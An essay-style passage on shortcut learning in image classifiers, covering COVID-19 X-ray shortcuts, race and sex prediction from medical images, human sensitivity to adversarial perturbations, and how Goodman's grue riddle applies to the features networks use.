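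Maps of which pixels most influenced the networks often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. They also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. About four of these swaps raised the odds as much for the negative image, and none lowered them as much for the positive one. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

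The networks may also have learned something about the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a second program to turn negative images into positive ones, it made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does, but it often added or removed markers too.

Later work suggests that the problem depends on how people assemble a collection. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast alone distinguished positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals. As with ordinary photographs, more data does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which names shortcut learning as a major reason so few COVID-19 models were usable in clinics.

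### Shortcuts that work at other hospitals

A fall in accuracy at a new hospital is good evidence that a network uses a shortcut, but steady accuracy is weaker evidence that it doesn't. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, both at new hospitals and at those that supplied the training data. If men make up more of the COVID-19 cases in both places, a network can improve its accuracy in both by recognising men, without detecting any sign of the disease. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both of their collections. They concluded that some of the performance that survived in new hospitals was due to shortcuts.

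Zech and colleagues give an example of a shortcut that might work almost anywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network can identify many collapsed lungs by detecting the tube. Since hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network may do well in every test. But it will miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube yet, and these patients most need a diagnosis.

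### Predicting the race that patients report

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, using only the labels Asian, Black and White. They excluded Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded this group in different ways. They also excluded groups too small to analyse, such as Native American patients. The researchers define race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see a person with how the person identifies, and they note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them.

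The networks therefore predicted patients' self-reported race, not their measured ancestry. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) describes self-reported race as an imperfect proxy for genetic ancestry that also captures social, environmental and healthcare-related factors.

A network can predict a social category that has no direct sign in the body. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) predicted patients' type of insurance with an AUC of 0.70. The network seemed to focus on bone edges and joints, which suggests that it was estimating age and using that to predict insurance.

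Gichoya and colleagues used three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University in Atlanta. They trained on each in turn and tested on all three. These are the AUCs for distinguishing Black patients from the others:

| Training images | MIMIC-CXR test | CheXpert test | Emory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
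| CheXpert | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

The results for White patients were similar. For Asian patients, the lowest score on a new collection was 0.914. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients in chest CT scans, with an AUC of 0.96 on scans from the collection they were trained on and 0.87 and 0.90 on two others. In mammograms, the AUC was 0.81.

An earlier attempt, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, was much less successful, with an AUC of 0.66 for race on a collection of 1,296 images. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it trained most of the network on other collections and then adjusted only the last layers.

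### Body mass, disease and bone

Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible explanations by giving simple programs each suspected clue without the image. For example, if body mass index (weight divided by height squared) explained the result, a program should predict race about as well from that number alone as from the image.

| Information given to the program | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
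| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diseases | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of these comes close to the scores from images. The networks did just as well on X-rays in which radiologists had found nothing wrong, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.95. When the researchers limited the brightness of the images to remove information about bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert. They acknowledge that they could not check whether traces of bone remained.

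A network trained on a set balanced for disease scored only 0.75, which fits less well with the other tests. Balancing usually means discarding images, so the lower score may be due to a smaller training set, but disease may also contribute more than the other tests suggest.

The paper's summary claims that the predictions are "not due to proxies", which is stronger than the tests support. The tests show that no single recorded measurement, or combination of a few, explains the predictions. But an X-ray shows far more about a person's build than body mass index does, and many small differences in build could together be enough to predict race.

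### Filtered and degraded images

Gichoya and colleagues also altered the images to find out where the information about race was. Unlike the metal markers in the pneumonia study, it was spread across the image. Removing any one square of a three-by-three grid made little difference, and in most cases a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Models predicted race better from images without the lungs than from images of the lungs alone, but best from the full image.

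The information was also present in both coarse and fine detail. Networks trained on images blurred to remove fine detail stayed accurate until the blurring was severe. Networks trained on the fine detail alone stayed accurate even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

The signal was still fragile in some ways. The AUC was above 0.95 for images of at least 160 by 160 pixels and lower for smaller ones, though better than chance even at 4 by 4. It fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 when the researchers added noise, and to between 0.64 and 0.72 when they blurred the images. It also fell on photographs of X-rays, but stayed better than chance.

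### Bodies or procedures

The networks could be using differences between patients' bodies, which might come from ancestry, diet, work or illness, or differences in how hospitals take and process images of different patients. Gichoya and colleagues thought the second explanation less likely. Their results held for networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment. They also wrote that staff had imaged all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert in the same locations and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

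Later evidence casts doubt on that presumption. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, examined how the settings used to take and process an X-ray affect these predictions. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report his finding that technical factors such as the view contribute substantially. They also cite evidence that a program can predict race from an X-ray's histogram, which counts the pixels at each level of grey but doesn't record where they are. The histogram result fits either explanation, because the grey levels depend on both the density of a patient's tissues and how the image was exposed and processed.

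Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, took a different approach. They trained an image generator alongside a race classifier, searched for changes to the generated X-rays that most affected the classifier's output, and showed these changes to a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists. Three changes made the classifier more likely to predict that a patient was Black:

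- More conspicuous bones, which may indicate denser bone. The panel noted that studies have reported differences in bone density between racial groups, but that these could result from environment as well as biology.
- Smaller upper lungs. The panel thought this was probably a confounder, since larger upper lungs can be a sign of chronic lung disease, and diagnosis and screening may differ between groups.
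- Lower collarbones relative to the lungs. Collarbones appear higher in X-rays taken at the bedside, so this may reflect which patients had which kind of X-ray.

In this collection, the ratio of White to Black patients was higher among images taken from front to back, as bedside X-rays usually are. The panel had expected the opposite. Because Black patients have higher rates of hospitalisation, it expected them to have more bedside X-rays, and therefore expected higher collarbones to point towards Black race. Lang and colleagues stress that their method produces hypotheses and does not establish causes.

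A network may use bone when it is available and still do well without it, because the other clues are enough. The bone result may therefore be compatible with Gichoya and colleagues' finding that networks do well without information about bone density, although the two seem to conflict.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, argue that non-biological confounders largely drive a classifier's predictions of race from chest X-rays. They trained a race classifier, selected X-rays that it confidently labelled White or Asian, and used a system of vision-language models to describe how the two sets differed. Descriptions of the White set mentioned more medical devices, such as implanted ports for giving drugs. For the Asian set, seven of the top ten differences described normal findings.

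This conclusion goes too far. Their system describes images in the language of radiology reports, so it is likely to miss differences that radiologists don't write about, which are the ones of interest here. Its top answer was right for only 47 per cent of the known differences in the team's own benchmark. A difference between two sets of images may also play no part in the classifier's decisions. Devices can't explain why a classifier can predict race from almost any ninth of an X-ray.

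Results from other kinds of scan are mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, even at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate, did not carry over well, and seemed to depend on confounders. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks predicted race very accurately, mostly from areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin and faults in the image. This result supports the view that networks use a mixture of features of the patient's body and traces of the scanning process.

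A mixture also seems most likely for chest X-rays, because no single practice could produce such high scores. For a clue that is either present or absent, the AUC is

0.5 + (difference in rates) / 2

For a single yes-or-no feature to give an AUC of 0.98, its frequency must differ by 96 percentage points between the two groups, as it would if staff used one type of machine for 98 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of the other. Nobody has reported a difference that large. The same calculation rules out any single yes-or-no anatomical trait, so the networks are probably combining many weak clues.

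### Whether diagnostic networks use race

Gichoya and colleagues worried that a network trained to diagnose disease might use race as a shortcut. They cited evidence that such networks wrongly label Black patients healthy more often, and wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability". Sutariya and Petersen are more cautious, noting that a network's ability to learn race does not show that it uses race for diagnosis, and that performance differences between groups tend to disappear when researchers control for age, sex and disease.

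They also measured how much information about race a diagnostic network retains. They trained a network to detect diseases in MIMIC-CXR images, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal representation. The AUC was 0.639 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.623 on CheXpert, far below what networks trained to predict race achieve. (The comparison is rough, because this test also included Hispanic patients.)

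Cropping the images to a box around the lungs left the race score on MIMIC-CXR about the same, at 0.641, but lowered it to 0.593 on CheXpert. The network's diagnostic AUC on CheXpert fell only slightly, from 0.742 to 0.738. Sutariya and Petersen see cropping as an easy way to reduce the risk of racial shortcuts. The results also suggest that the clues left after cropping were more specific to the Boston hospital, though the differences are small.

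### What success at several hospitals can show

The explanations have different implications for where a race classifier should work. If it relies on differences between patients' bodies, it should keep working when a hospital changes its machines, views or image processing, but it might fail in a country where the people who call themselves Black or Asian have different ancestry, diets or working lives. If it relies on differences in hospital procedures, it should work wherever hospitals treat the groups differently in the same ways as in the training data, and fail where they treat everyone alike. If it relies on both, it should lose some accuracy when either kind of difference changes or disappears.

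The tests at Boston, Stanford and Atlanta can't distinguish between these explanations if the hospitals share the relevant practices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two hospitals both use portable machines for 60 per cent of their Black patients and 30 per cent of their White patients. A network that detects only the portable machine has an AUC of 0.65 at both. A network that detects only some feature of the ribs would have the same AUC at both if that feature were visible in the same percentages of patients. Success at the second hospital, or at any number of others with the same practices, is equally likely on either explanation, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

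Testing at a third hospital that uses the same machine for every patient would distinguish the two networks, because the first network's AUC would fall to 0.5 while the second's would stay at 0.65. Which hospitals researchers test on therefore matters more than how many, and they can choose well only if they know how each hospital takes its images.

Another approach is to separate the effects of the body from those of the scanning procedure within each image. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) splits each brain scan into an anatomical image, which suppresses the effects of the scanner settings, and a summary of the contrast, which contains as little anatomy as possible. It then trains separate models to predict race, age and sex from each. Any anatomy left in the contrast summary would make the scanning procedure look more important than it is.

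A more direct test for chest X-rays would process the same raw images with several settings, chosen without regard to race, and check whether the predictions change. This would show how much the processing contributes, but not how much the view or the exposure does, because staff choose those before they take the image.

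## Whether people can learn to see what the networks use

Radiologists can't see a patient's race in an X-ray, and nobody can see the faint patterns in the relabelled photographs. This may be because the information never reaches the eye, or because people haven't learned what to look for. Practice could help only in the second case.

People cannot learn to see some perturbations, however much they practice. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that a perturbation can be too small to change any pixel value on a monitor, so the person sees the original picture while the network processes the altered one. Other perturbations do change the displayed image, and researchers have tested whether these push people towards the same wrong answers as networks.

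### Cats and dogs in a sixteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people each image for about a sixteenth of a second, then covered it with random patterns. Participants pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers computed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, after adding to some of them a layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32/255 or 40/255, at least eight times the limit in the experiments on medical images. The changes were visible, but people with unlimited time generally still named the original object.

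In one test, both answers offered were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation had no effect, people would pick the targeted class half the time. They picked it significantly more often than that for all three pairs of classes (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage).

In the other test, one button was the correct answer, and people made more mistakes on perturbed images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with the same design and numbers of participants, puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Two networks that had not been used to make the perturbations were fooled by them 57 to 89 per cent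 of the time, and the upside-down versions changed those networks' answers less than 1.5 per cent of the time.

People may have made some of the extra mistakes because the perturbation covered up details they needed. Even with unlimited time to look at the cats and dogs, people in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment got 13.5 per cent of the perturbed images wrong, compared with 8.9 per cent of the upside-down controls. The aeroplane test is better evidence, because hiding parts of an aeroplane wouldn't make anyone favour "dog" over "cat".

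### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone took images that other researchers had made to fool networks and asked people to guess the network's answer. Many of the images were abstract patterns that a network confidently labelled as objects. In the first experiment, people saw 48 of these, each with the network's label and one random alternative, and chose the network's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

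For most of their other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many participants did better than chance. When people had all 48 labels to choose from, 88 per cent did. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this is a poor measure of how much people agree with networks. Someone who guesses at random will match the network on one image in 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those with exactly one. By this rule, about 45 per cent of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on even half of the images.

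Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead:

| Task | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Which of eight static-like images fits a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 73.5% | 50% |
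| 3D objects with altered surfaces | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, but much of it depends on which other labels people were offered. One pattern contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". People can easily pick "volcano" over random labels. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit an orange curve about as well. Across ten such images, people agreed with the network 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent when the alternatives were random. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The network chose its label from 1,000 classes, including those three alternatives, with over 99 per cent confidence.

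How often people agree with the networks also depends on which images are tested. Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images and asked people which of three best matched a label. Agreement with the networks was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image. They also chose images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. When people chose between competing labels for these images, they agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. An image that many networks misclassify in the same way is therefore not especially likely to mislead people in that way.

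These experiments mostly concern visible patterns. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could guess the network's label when an attack makes tiny changes across a whole photograph, as in a well-known picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon". They suspected that eyesight limits people in such cases. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main difference between people and networks, because networks also misclassify objects after changes that people see clearly but ignore, such as a new colour or pose.

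Zhou and Firestone found a hint that practice helps. People matched the static-like images more accurately over the eight trials, although nobody told them which answers were right.

### Two omelettes and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues wanted to test perturbations as small as those that fool networks, and to let people look for as long as they liked. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph. Suppose the photograph shows an omelette, and one version is perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, people had to pick the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always picked the more distorted picture would choose the same one for both questions and score 50 per cent overall.

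About 390 people took part in this experiment, and similar numbers in two others. One of those two compared versions of a cat picture that the researchers had made more and less cat-like to networks, and the other compared a perturbation with its mirror image. Across perturbation limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, people's choices followed the perturbations 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

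At the smallest perturbation limit, people in the omelette-type experiment chose the predicted picture 52 per cent of the time. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. If each choice either follows the perturbation or is a coin toss, people followed it on 4 per cent of trials and the network followed it on about 71 per cent. People could not detect an effect this small in their own choices, because a score over 100 coin tosses typically varies by 5 points by chance. The effect becomes clear only when researchers pool thousands of choices.

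People may be responding partly to ordinary features such as edges. When Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from two kinds of network, people found those from a vision transformer more convincing than those from a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, often along the outlines of the object, and people tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16). This suggests that some perturbations work on people by slightly changing features they can see, much as Springer and colleagues' idea of entangled features would predict.

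Being swayed by a pattern is also different from using it to classify. In these experiments, both pictures showed the same omelette, so people couldn't answer the question from the visible content. When they had to say what a single perturbed picture showed, they made few mistakes even at 16/255. To test whether people use the faint patterns in everyday recognition, researchers could remove them from ordinary photographs and check whether people get worse at naming the objects. They could also train people on a fixed-target set, with its cats labelled "deer", and test them on normal pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues did with networks. None of these four studies did either. Their results suggest that people have some sensitivity to such patterns, but don't show that people rely on them.

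Buckner asked whether people would use non-robust features in their own classifications if they could recognise them. Nobody has taught people to recognise the ones in CIFAR-10, but researchers have tried something similar with photographs of the eye.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors have examined the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s, and they routinely photograph it to look for disease. They did not know that such a photograph could show a patient's sex.

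Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 both on 12,026 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project, and on 999 patients from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. About 90 per cent of the UK Biobank participants were White and few had diabetes, while most of the EyePACS patients were Hispanic and diabetic, and the clinics used several makes of camera.

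However, both sources had also supplied training images, so the test used new patients under the same conditions as in training. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (June 2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on 173,819 UK Biobank photographs, using a commercial service that designs and trains networks without any programming by the user. On later participants in the same project, the network had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5 per cent of images correctly. On 252 photographs from a new source, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, it classified 78.6 per cent correctly, where always answering "female" would score 54.2 per cent.

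Most of the drop came from diseased eyes. The network correctly identified sex in 85.4 per cent of the Moorfields images with a healthy fovea, the spot at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision, but in only 69.4 per cent of those with damage there. Sex was not associated with this kind of damage, so Korot and colleagues suggest that the network uses the fovea and that disease hides the information it uses. The feature therefore carried over to a new hospital in healthy eyes. The new setting was fairly similar to the old one, since the patients were also British and the camera was a later model from the same manufacturer.

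Results elsewhere vary. A review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, describes another network that reached an AUC of 0.80 from retinal photographs.

### From a network's output to five measurements

Knowing that a network can do this doesn't tell a doctor what to look for. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out, using only photographs of healthy eyes:

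1. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs, about a five-hundredth of the number that Poplin and colleagues used. It reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of test images.
2. They made maps of the regions that most influenced the network, and had a program alter photographs to look more "male" or more "female" to it. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more prominent optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. From this, the team wrote down 14 differences that they could measure.
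3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs and kept nine that differed between the sexes.
4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, with a stricter statistical test to allow for the number of comparisons. Five held up.

The blood vessels in male eyes had more branches and branching points, had a greater total length, and covered more of the upper outer retina. The area around the optic disc was darker.

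The last step was essential because differences found in the 100 photographs shrank in the 400. Men and women differed in the number of branching points by 0.98 standard deviations in the 100 photographs, but by only 0.30 in the 400. The difference in the share of the whole retina covered by vessels fell from 0.59 to almost nothing. Picking the largest differences in a small sample favours those that chance has exaggerated. Delavari and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier Japanese study, which compared about 40 measurements between men and women without correcting for the number of tests. With 40 tests at the usual 5 per cent level, about two would look significant by chance.

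All five confirmed differences are small. If the number of branching points follows a bell curve in each sex, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen male eye has more than a randomly chosen female eye 58 per cent of the time.

### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw one male and one female eye side by side and picked the male one. They did 100 trials without feedback, then about 15 minutes of training, then another 100 trials without feedback. The training was an illustrated presentation followed by 50 practice pairs, with the right answer shown after each.

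| | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Before training, neither group did significantly better than chance, so the ophthalmologists had not learned to tell male eyes from female ones in their years of looking at retinas. After training, both groups improved by about 14 points. They had done even better during practice, perhaps because the practice pairs were clearer examples.

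We can compare the participants' scores directly with a network's AUC, which measures success at the same task. Their 66 per cent is close to the 0.66 and 0.73 of the network that the lesson came from, but far below the 0.97 of Poplin and colleagues' networks. People learned to see part of what networks can use, and nobody has yet described the rest.

It is less clear that the participants learned exactly the five differences. If these were independent and followed bell curves, someone who measured and combined them perfectly would pick the correct eye about 65 per cent of the time. Three of them describe nearly the same thing, so the real limit is probably lower. The participants did slightly better than that. They may have picked up something else from the practice pairs, or the program that measured the vessels may have been less precise than a human eye. The study had no group that practised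 with feedback but never saw the presentation, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

Delavari and colleagues compare their result with older research on sexing day-old chicks, a job thought to take long experience. Once researchers had identified a simple visual difference and explained it to novices, the novices quickly did as well as professionals. In both cases, the feature was hard to find but fairly easy to use.

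The same team has since looked for differences between men and women in how diabetes damages the retina. For *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), they selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women matched in age, ethnicity and severity of disease, which makes it harder for a network to tell them apart by one of those factors.

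### A feature with no record of use

Before 2017, hardly anyone had tried to predict a person's sex from the look of the retina, so by Goodman's measure the hypothesis that this was possible had almost no entrenchment. Yet the differences were in photographs that doctors had been studying for decades. People hadn't tried mostly because they had little interest in doing so, since a doctor with the patient in the room doesn't need the retina to determine the patient's sex. A feature's absence from human practice is therefore weak evidence against it when nobody had a reason to look. It would be stronger evidence if people had searched hard, with measurements as well as by eye, and found nothing.

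The record can also change quickly. Within 15 minutes, 57 people began predicting from features that none of them had used before, and their predictions were right more often than chance. The features were no more reliable afterwards than before.

Learning to see a feature also doesn't show that it will predict the same thing elsewhere. Anyone could learn to recognise the metal marker that one hospital puts on its X-rays, but if they relied on it to diagnose pneumonia, they would make the same mistakes as the pneumonia networks. The trained ophthalmologists have shown their skill only on healthy eyes. Disease that misled Korot and colleagues' network might mislead them too, but it might not, because they looked more at the vessels and the optic disc than at the fovea.

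Some evidence suggests that the five differences hold more widely. According to the study's preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), the Vancouver patients whose photographs helped to train the network were 82 years old on average, while those in the final check were 43. The differences therefore appear in much younger adults, though at the same hospital. The Japanese study, whose participants averaged about 26 years old, also found differences in the vessels and around the optic disc.

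A person who can name a feature can look for it with another instrument, as a spectrometer can confirm colours that only birds see. Optical coherence tomography uses light to scan the retina in depth, and the preprint cites studies in which such scans suggested that retinal thickness differs between men and women. The network that had an AUC of 0.80 on photographs reached 0.84 on single cross-sections from these scans and 0.90 on whole volumes, a result that a quirk of retinal cameras would not explain.

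## How far the cases resemble grue

The sex differences in the retina resemble "grue" only in that they had hardly ever been used for prediction. Goodman defined "grue" so that no emerald in the sample could count against it, whereas nobody defined the features of the eye's blood vessels to fit a set of photographs. Most of the other features that classifiers use also differ from "grue", in ways that affect which answers to Goodman's riddle apply to them.

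### Exceptions, dates and names

Every green emerald examined before t is also grue by definition, but a shortcut usually has exceptions in the training data. In Waterbirds, 5 per cent of the waterbirds in the training set are on land, and in the coloured digits, colour indicates the wrong label in 15 per cent of the training images. The data therefore contain some evidence that the shortcut does not always match the label, even if ordinary training gives that evidence little weight.

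In the COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues first used, the source of an image matched the diagnosis perfectly. But one X-ray of a healthy patient from a source of the positive images would have broken that match, whereas no stone examined before t could separate "grue" from "green".

Whether an emerald is grue also depends on whether someone examined it before t, while a photograph shows grass no matter who looks at it or when. The nearest equivalent to "grue" in a classifier is memorisation. For example, a rule could give each training image its stored label and call everything else a camel. This rule fits every training image, and which half applies to a picture depends only on whether the picture was in the training set. A held-out test exposes this rule, but not one that switches only for cases outside the whole collection, as the predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues built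 does.

"Grass", "elephant skin" and "metal marker" are ordinary terms that people have long used, while the faint patterns have no names. Even the simplest kind of pattern, a weighted sum of the pixel values in a 32-by-32 colour photograph, takes 3,072 numbers to write down. This makes the patterns strange to people, but emeralds would be just as green if no language had a word for the colour. The problem with "grue" is a different one, since anyone can define it in a sentence.

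### Goodman's rule of elimination

Goodman favours "green" over "grue" because "green" is the much better entrenched predicate. He applies this preference only to hypotheses that have some known instances, no known counterexamples, and some unchecked cases. The better entrenched hypothesis eliminates its rival unless it conflicts with a third that is even better entrenched.

Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to this solution. He thinks this is because Goodman saw the problem as codifying the inductions people accept, while most philosophers now see it differently.

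The ban on counterexamples already excludes many of the classifier cases. "Every red digit has the label 1" has thousands of exceptions in the training images, and so does the corresponding hypothesis about shape. We can restate both as percentages, but then they no longer conflict, because colour can match 85 per cent of the labels and shape 75 per cent in the same images.

When a pattern is faint, people may have no rival hypothesis to compare. Suppose a pattern predicts the label "deer". Someone could propose instead that it goes with "deer" in photographs taken before t and with "cat" in all others. The second hypothesis is obviously contrived, but neither predicate has been used before, so past use gives no grounds for eliminating either hypothesis in favor of the other.

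Goodman's partial answer was that a new predicate can inherit entrenchment from a broader one. People have often projected anatomical differences between the sexes, so "has many branching blood vessels" inherits some entrenchment from those projections, while a grue-like version that switches at time t does not. This doesn't help much with a pattern that nobody can classify as anatomy, lighting or image compression, because it is unclear which broader predicate it should inherit from.

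Goodman's rule does give an answer for Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-target images, in which cats have a faint deer pattern and the label "deer", but the answer is wrong. Because "looks like a cat" is far better entrenched than any description of the faint pattern, the rule favours the hypothesis that whatever looks like a cat gets the label "deer". That hypothesis is false of every ordinary photograph of a cat, whereas the faint patterns predict the true labels of ordinary photographs far better than chance.

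Goodman could fairly reply that his rule picks out reasonable inductions, which can still turn out false, and that the researchers had set these images up to mislead. But the example shows that a predicate's record is a poor guide when the images come from an unusual process, so the record alone is not enough to judge whether a strange feature will predict well.

### What the sampled things would otherwise have been like

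The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in "Grue" (1975) that nothing is wrong with the predicate "grue" itself, and that people may project any predicate as long as they respect a condition on their sample. Freitag, in *The Disjunctive Riddle and the Grue-Paradox*, states this condition for things of some kind K. Suppose that all the K's in the sample have both property F and property G. If we know that these K's would not have had G without F, the sample does not support the claim that K's without F have G.

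Someone who has seen only red, boiled lobsters shouldn't conclude that live ones are red, because the lobsters they saw would not have been red if nobody had boiled them. Being examined before t affects whether an emerald is grue, much as boiling affects whether a lobster is red. A green emerald examined before t would still have been green if nobody had examined it by then, but it would not have been grue. So we may project "green" from the sample but not "grue".

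The condition works well on the metal marker in Mount Sinai's X-rays. Suppose someone has seen pneumonia only in X-rays from Mount Sinai and wants to conclude that X-rays showing pneumonia carry this marker at every hospital. The condition blocks this conclusion because the images would not have carried the marker if another hospital had taken them.

But a classifier infers in the opposite direction, from the marker to the disease. Most of the patients with pneumonia would still have had it if they had gone to another hospital, so the condition doesn't rule out "X-rays with this marker show pneumonia". That hypothesis does little harm in Indiana anyway, because the X-rays there don't have the marker.

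The case of cows on grass weakens the analogy with grue further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100,000 cows and that 60,000 of them are standing on grass. Visitors photograph 2 per cent of the cows on grass and 0.1 per cent of the others, which gives 1,200 pictures with grass and 40 without. About 97 per cent of the photographed cows are on grass, compared with 60 per cent of all cows, because standing on grass made a cow more likely to be photographed. Yet Jackson's condition allows the projection, since each of the 1,240 cows would have been standing in the same place if nobody had photographed it.

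If we choose a different F, such as "lives on a farm with pastures", the condition does block the projection to cows elsewhere, because most of the photographed cows would not have been on grass if they had not lived on such a farm. But someone has to think of F first and know what would have happened without it. For the faint patterns in CIFAR-10, nobody knows whether a picture of a cat would have contained the pattern if it had come from another camera.

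A philosophical objection to Jackson is that people who grew up with "grue" could insist that an examined emerald would still have been grue if nobody had examined it, and would therefore have been blue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* attributes versions of this objection to Adina Roskies and Christopher Dorst. It replies that if these people believe an emerald's colour depends on whether anyone observes it, general science counts against them. If they instead accept the same physical facts as we do but judge similarity between possible situations differently, they don't mean what we mean by "would have been".

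With images, we can often avoid this argument by running an experiment. Researchers could photograph the same cats with two cameras, or save each photograph with and without compression, and see whether the pattern is still there.

Thorn and Schurz agree that some condition like Jackson's is necessary, but argue that it can't be sufficient. For example, a predicate could apply to any image that either fits an exact description of one of the 1,000 training images or shows a submarine. Every training image satisfies this predicate, and would have even if it had been left out of the training set. The condition therefore lets us conclude that all images satisfy the predicate. It would then follow that every image outside the training set shows a submarine, since none of them fits any of the 1,000 descriptions.

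### Sampling and confounding

Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Goodman’s Problem and Scientific Methodology* (2003), treated the riddle as a version of confounding, a familiar problem in research design. A confounding variable creates a misleading association between two other things. For example, people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often because many of them smoke. In the emerald sample, the confounding variable is whether a stone has been examined. Every stone in the sample has been examined, and whether it is grue depends on that.

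*Counterfactuals and Grue* explains that for Jackson the problem comes from knowing that the property depends on the sampling, while for Godfrey-Smith the dependence is enough, whether or not anyone knows about it. Godfrey-Smith's account suits classifiers better, since a training program has no background knowledge about hospitals or photographers, and its users may have none either.

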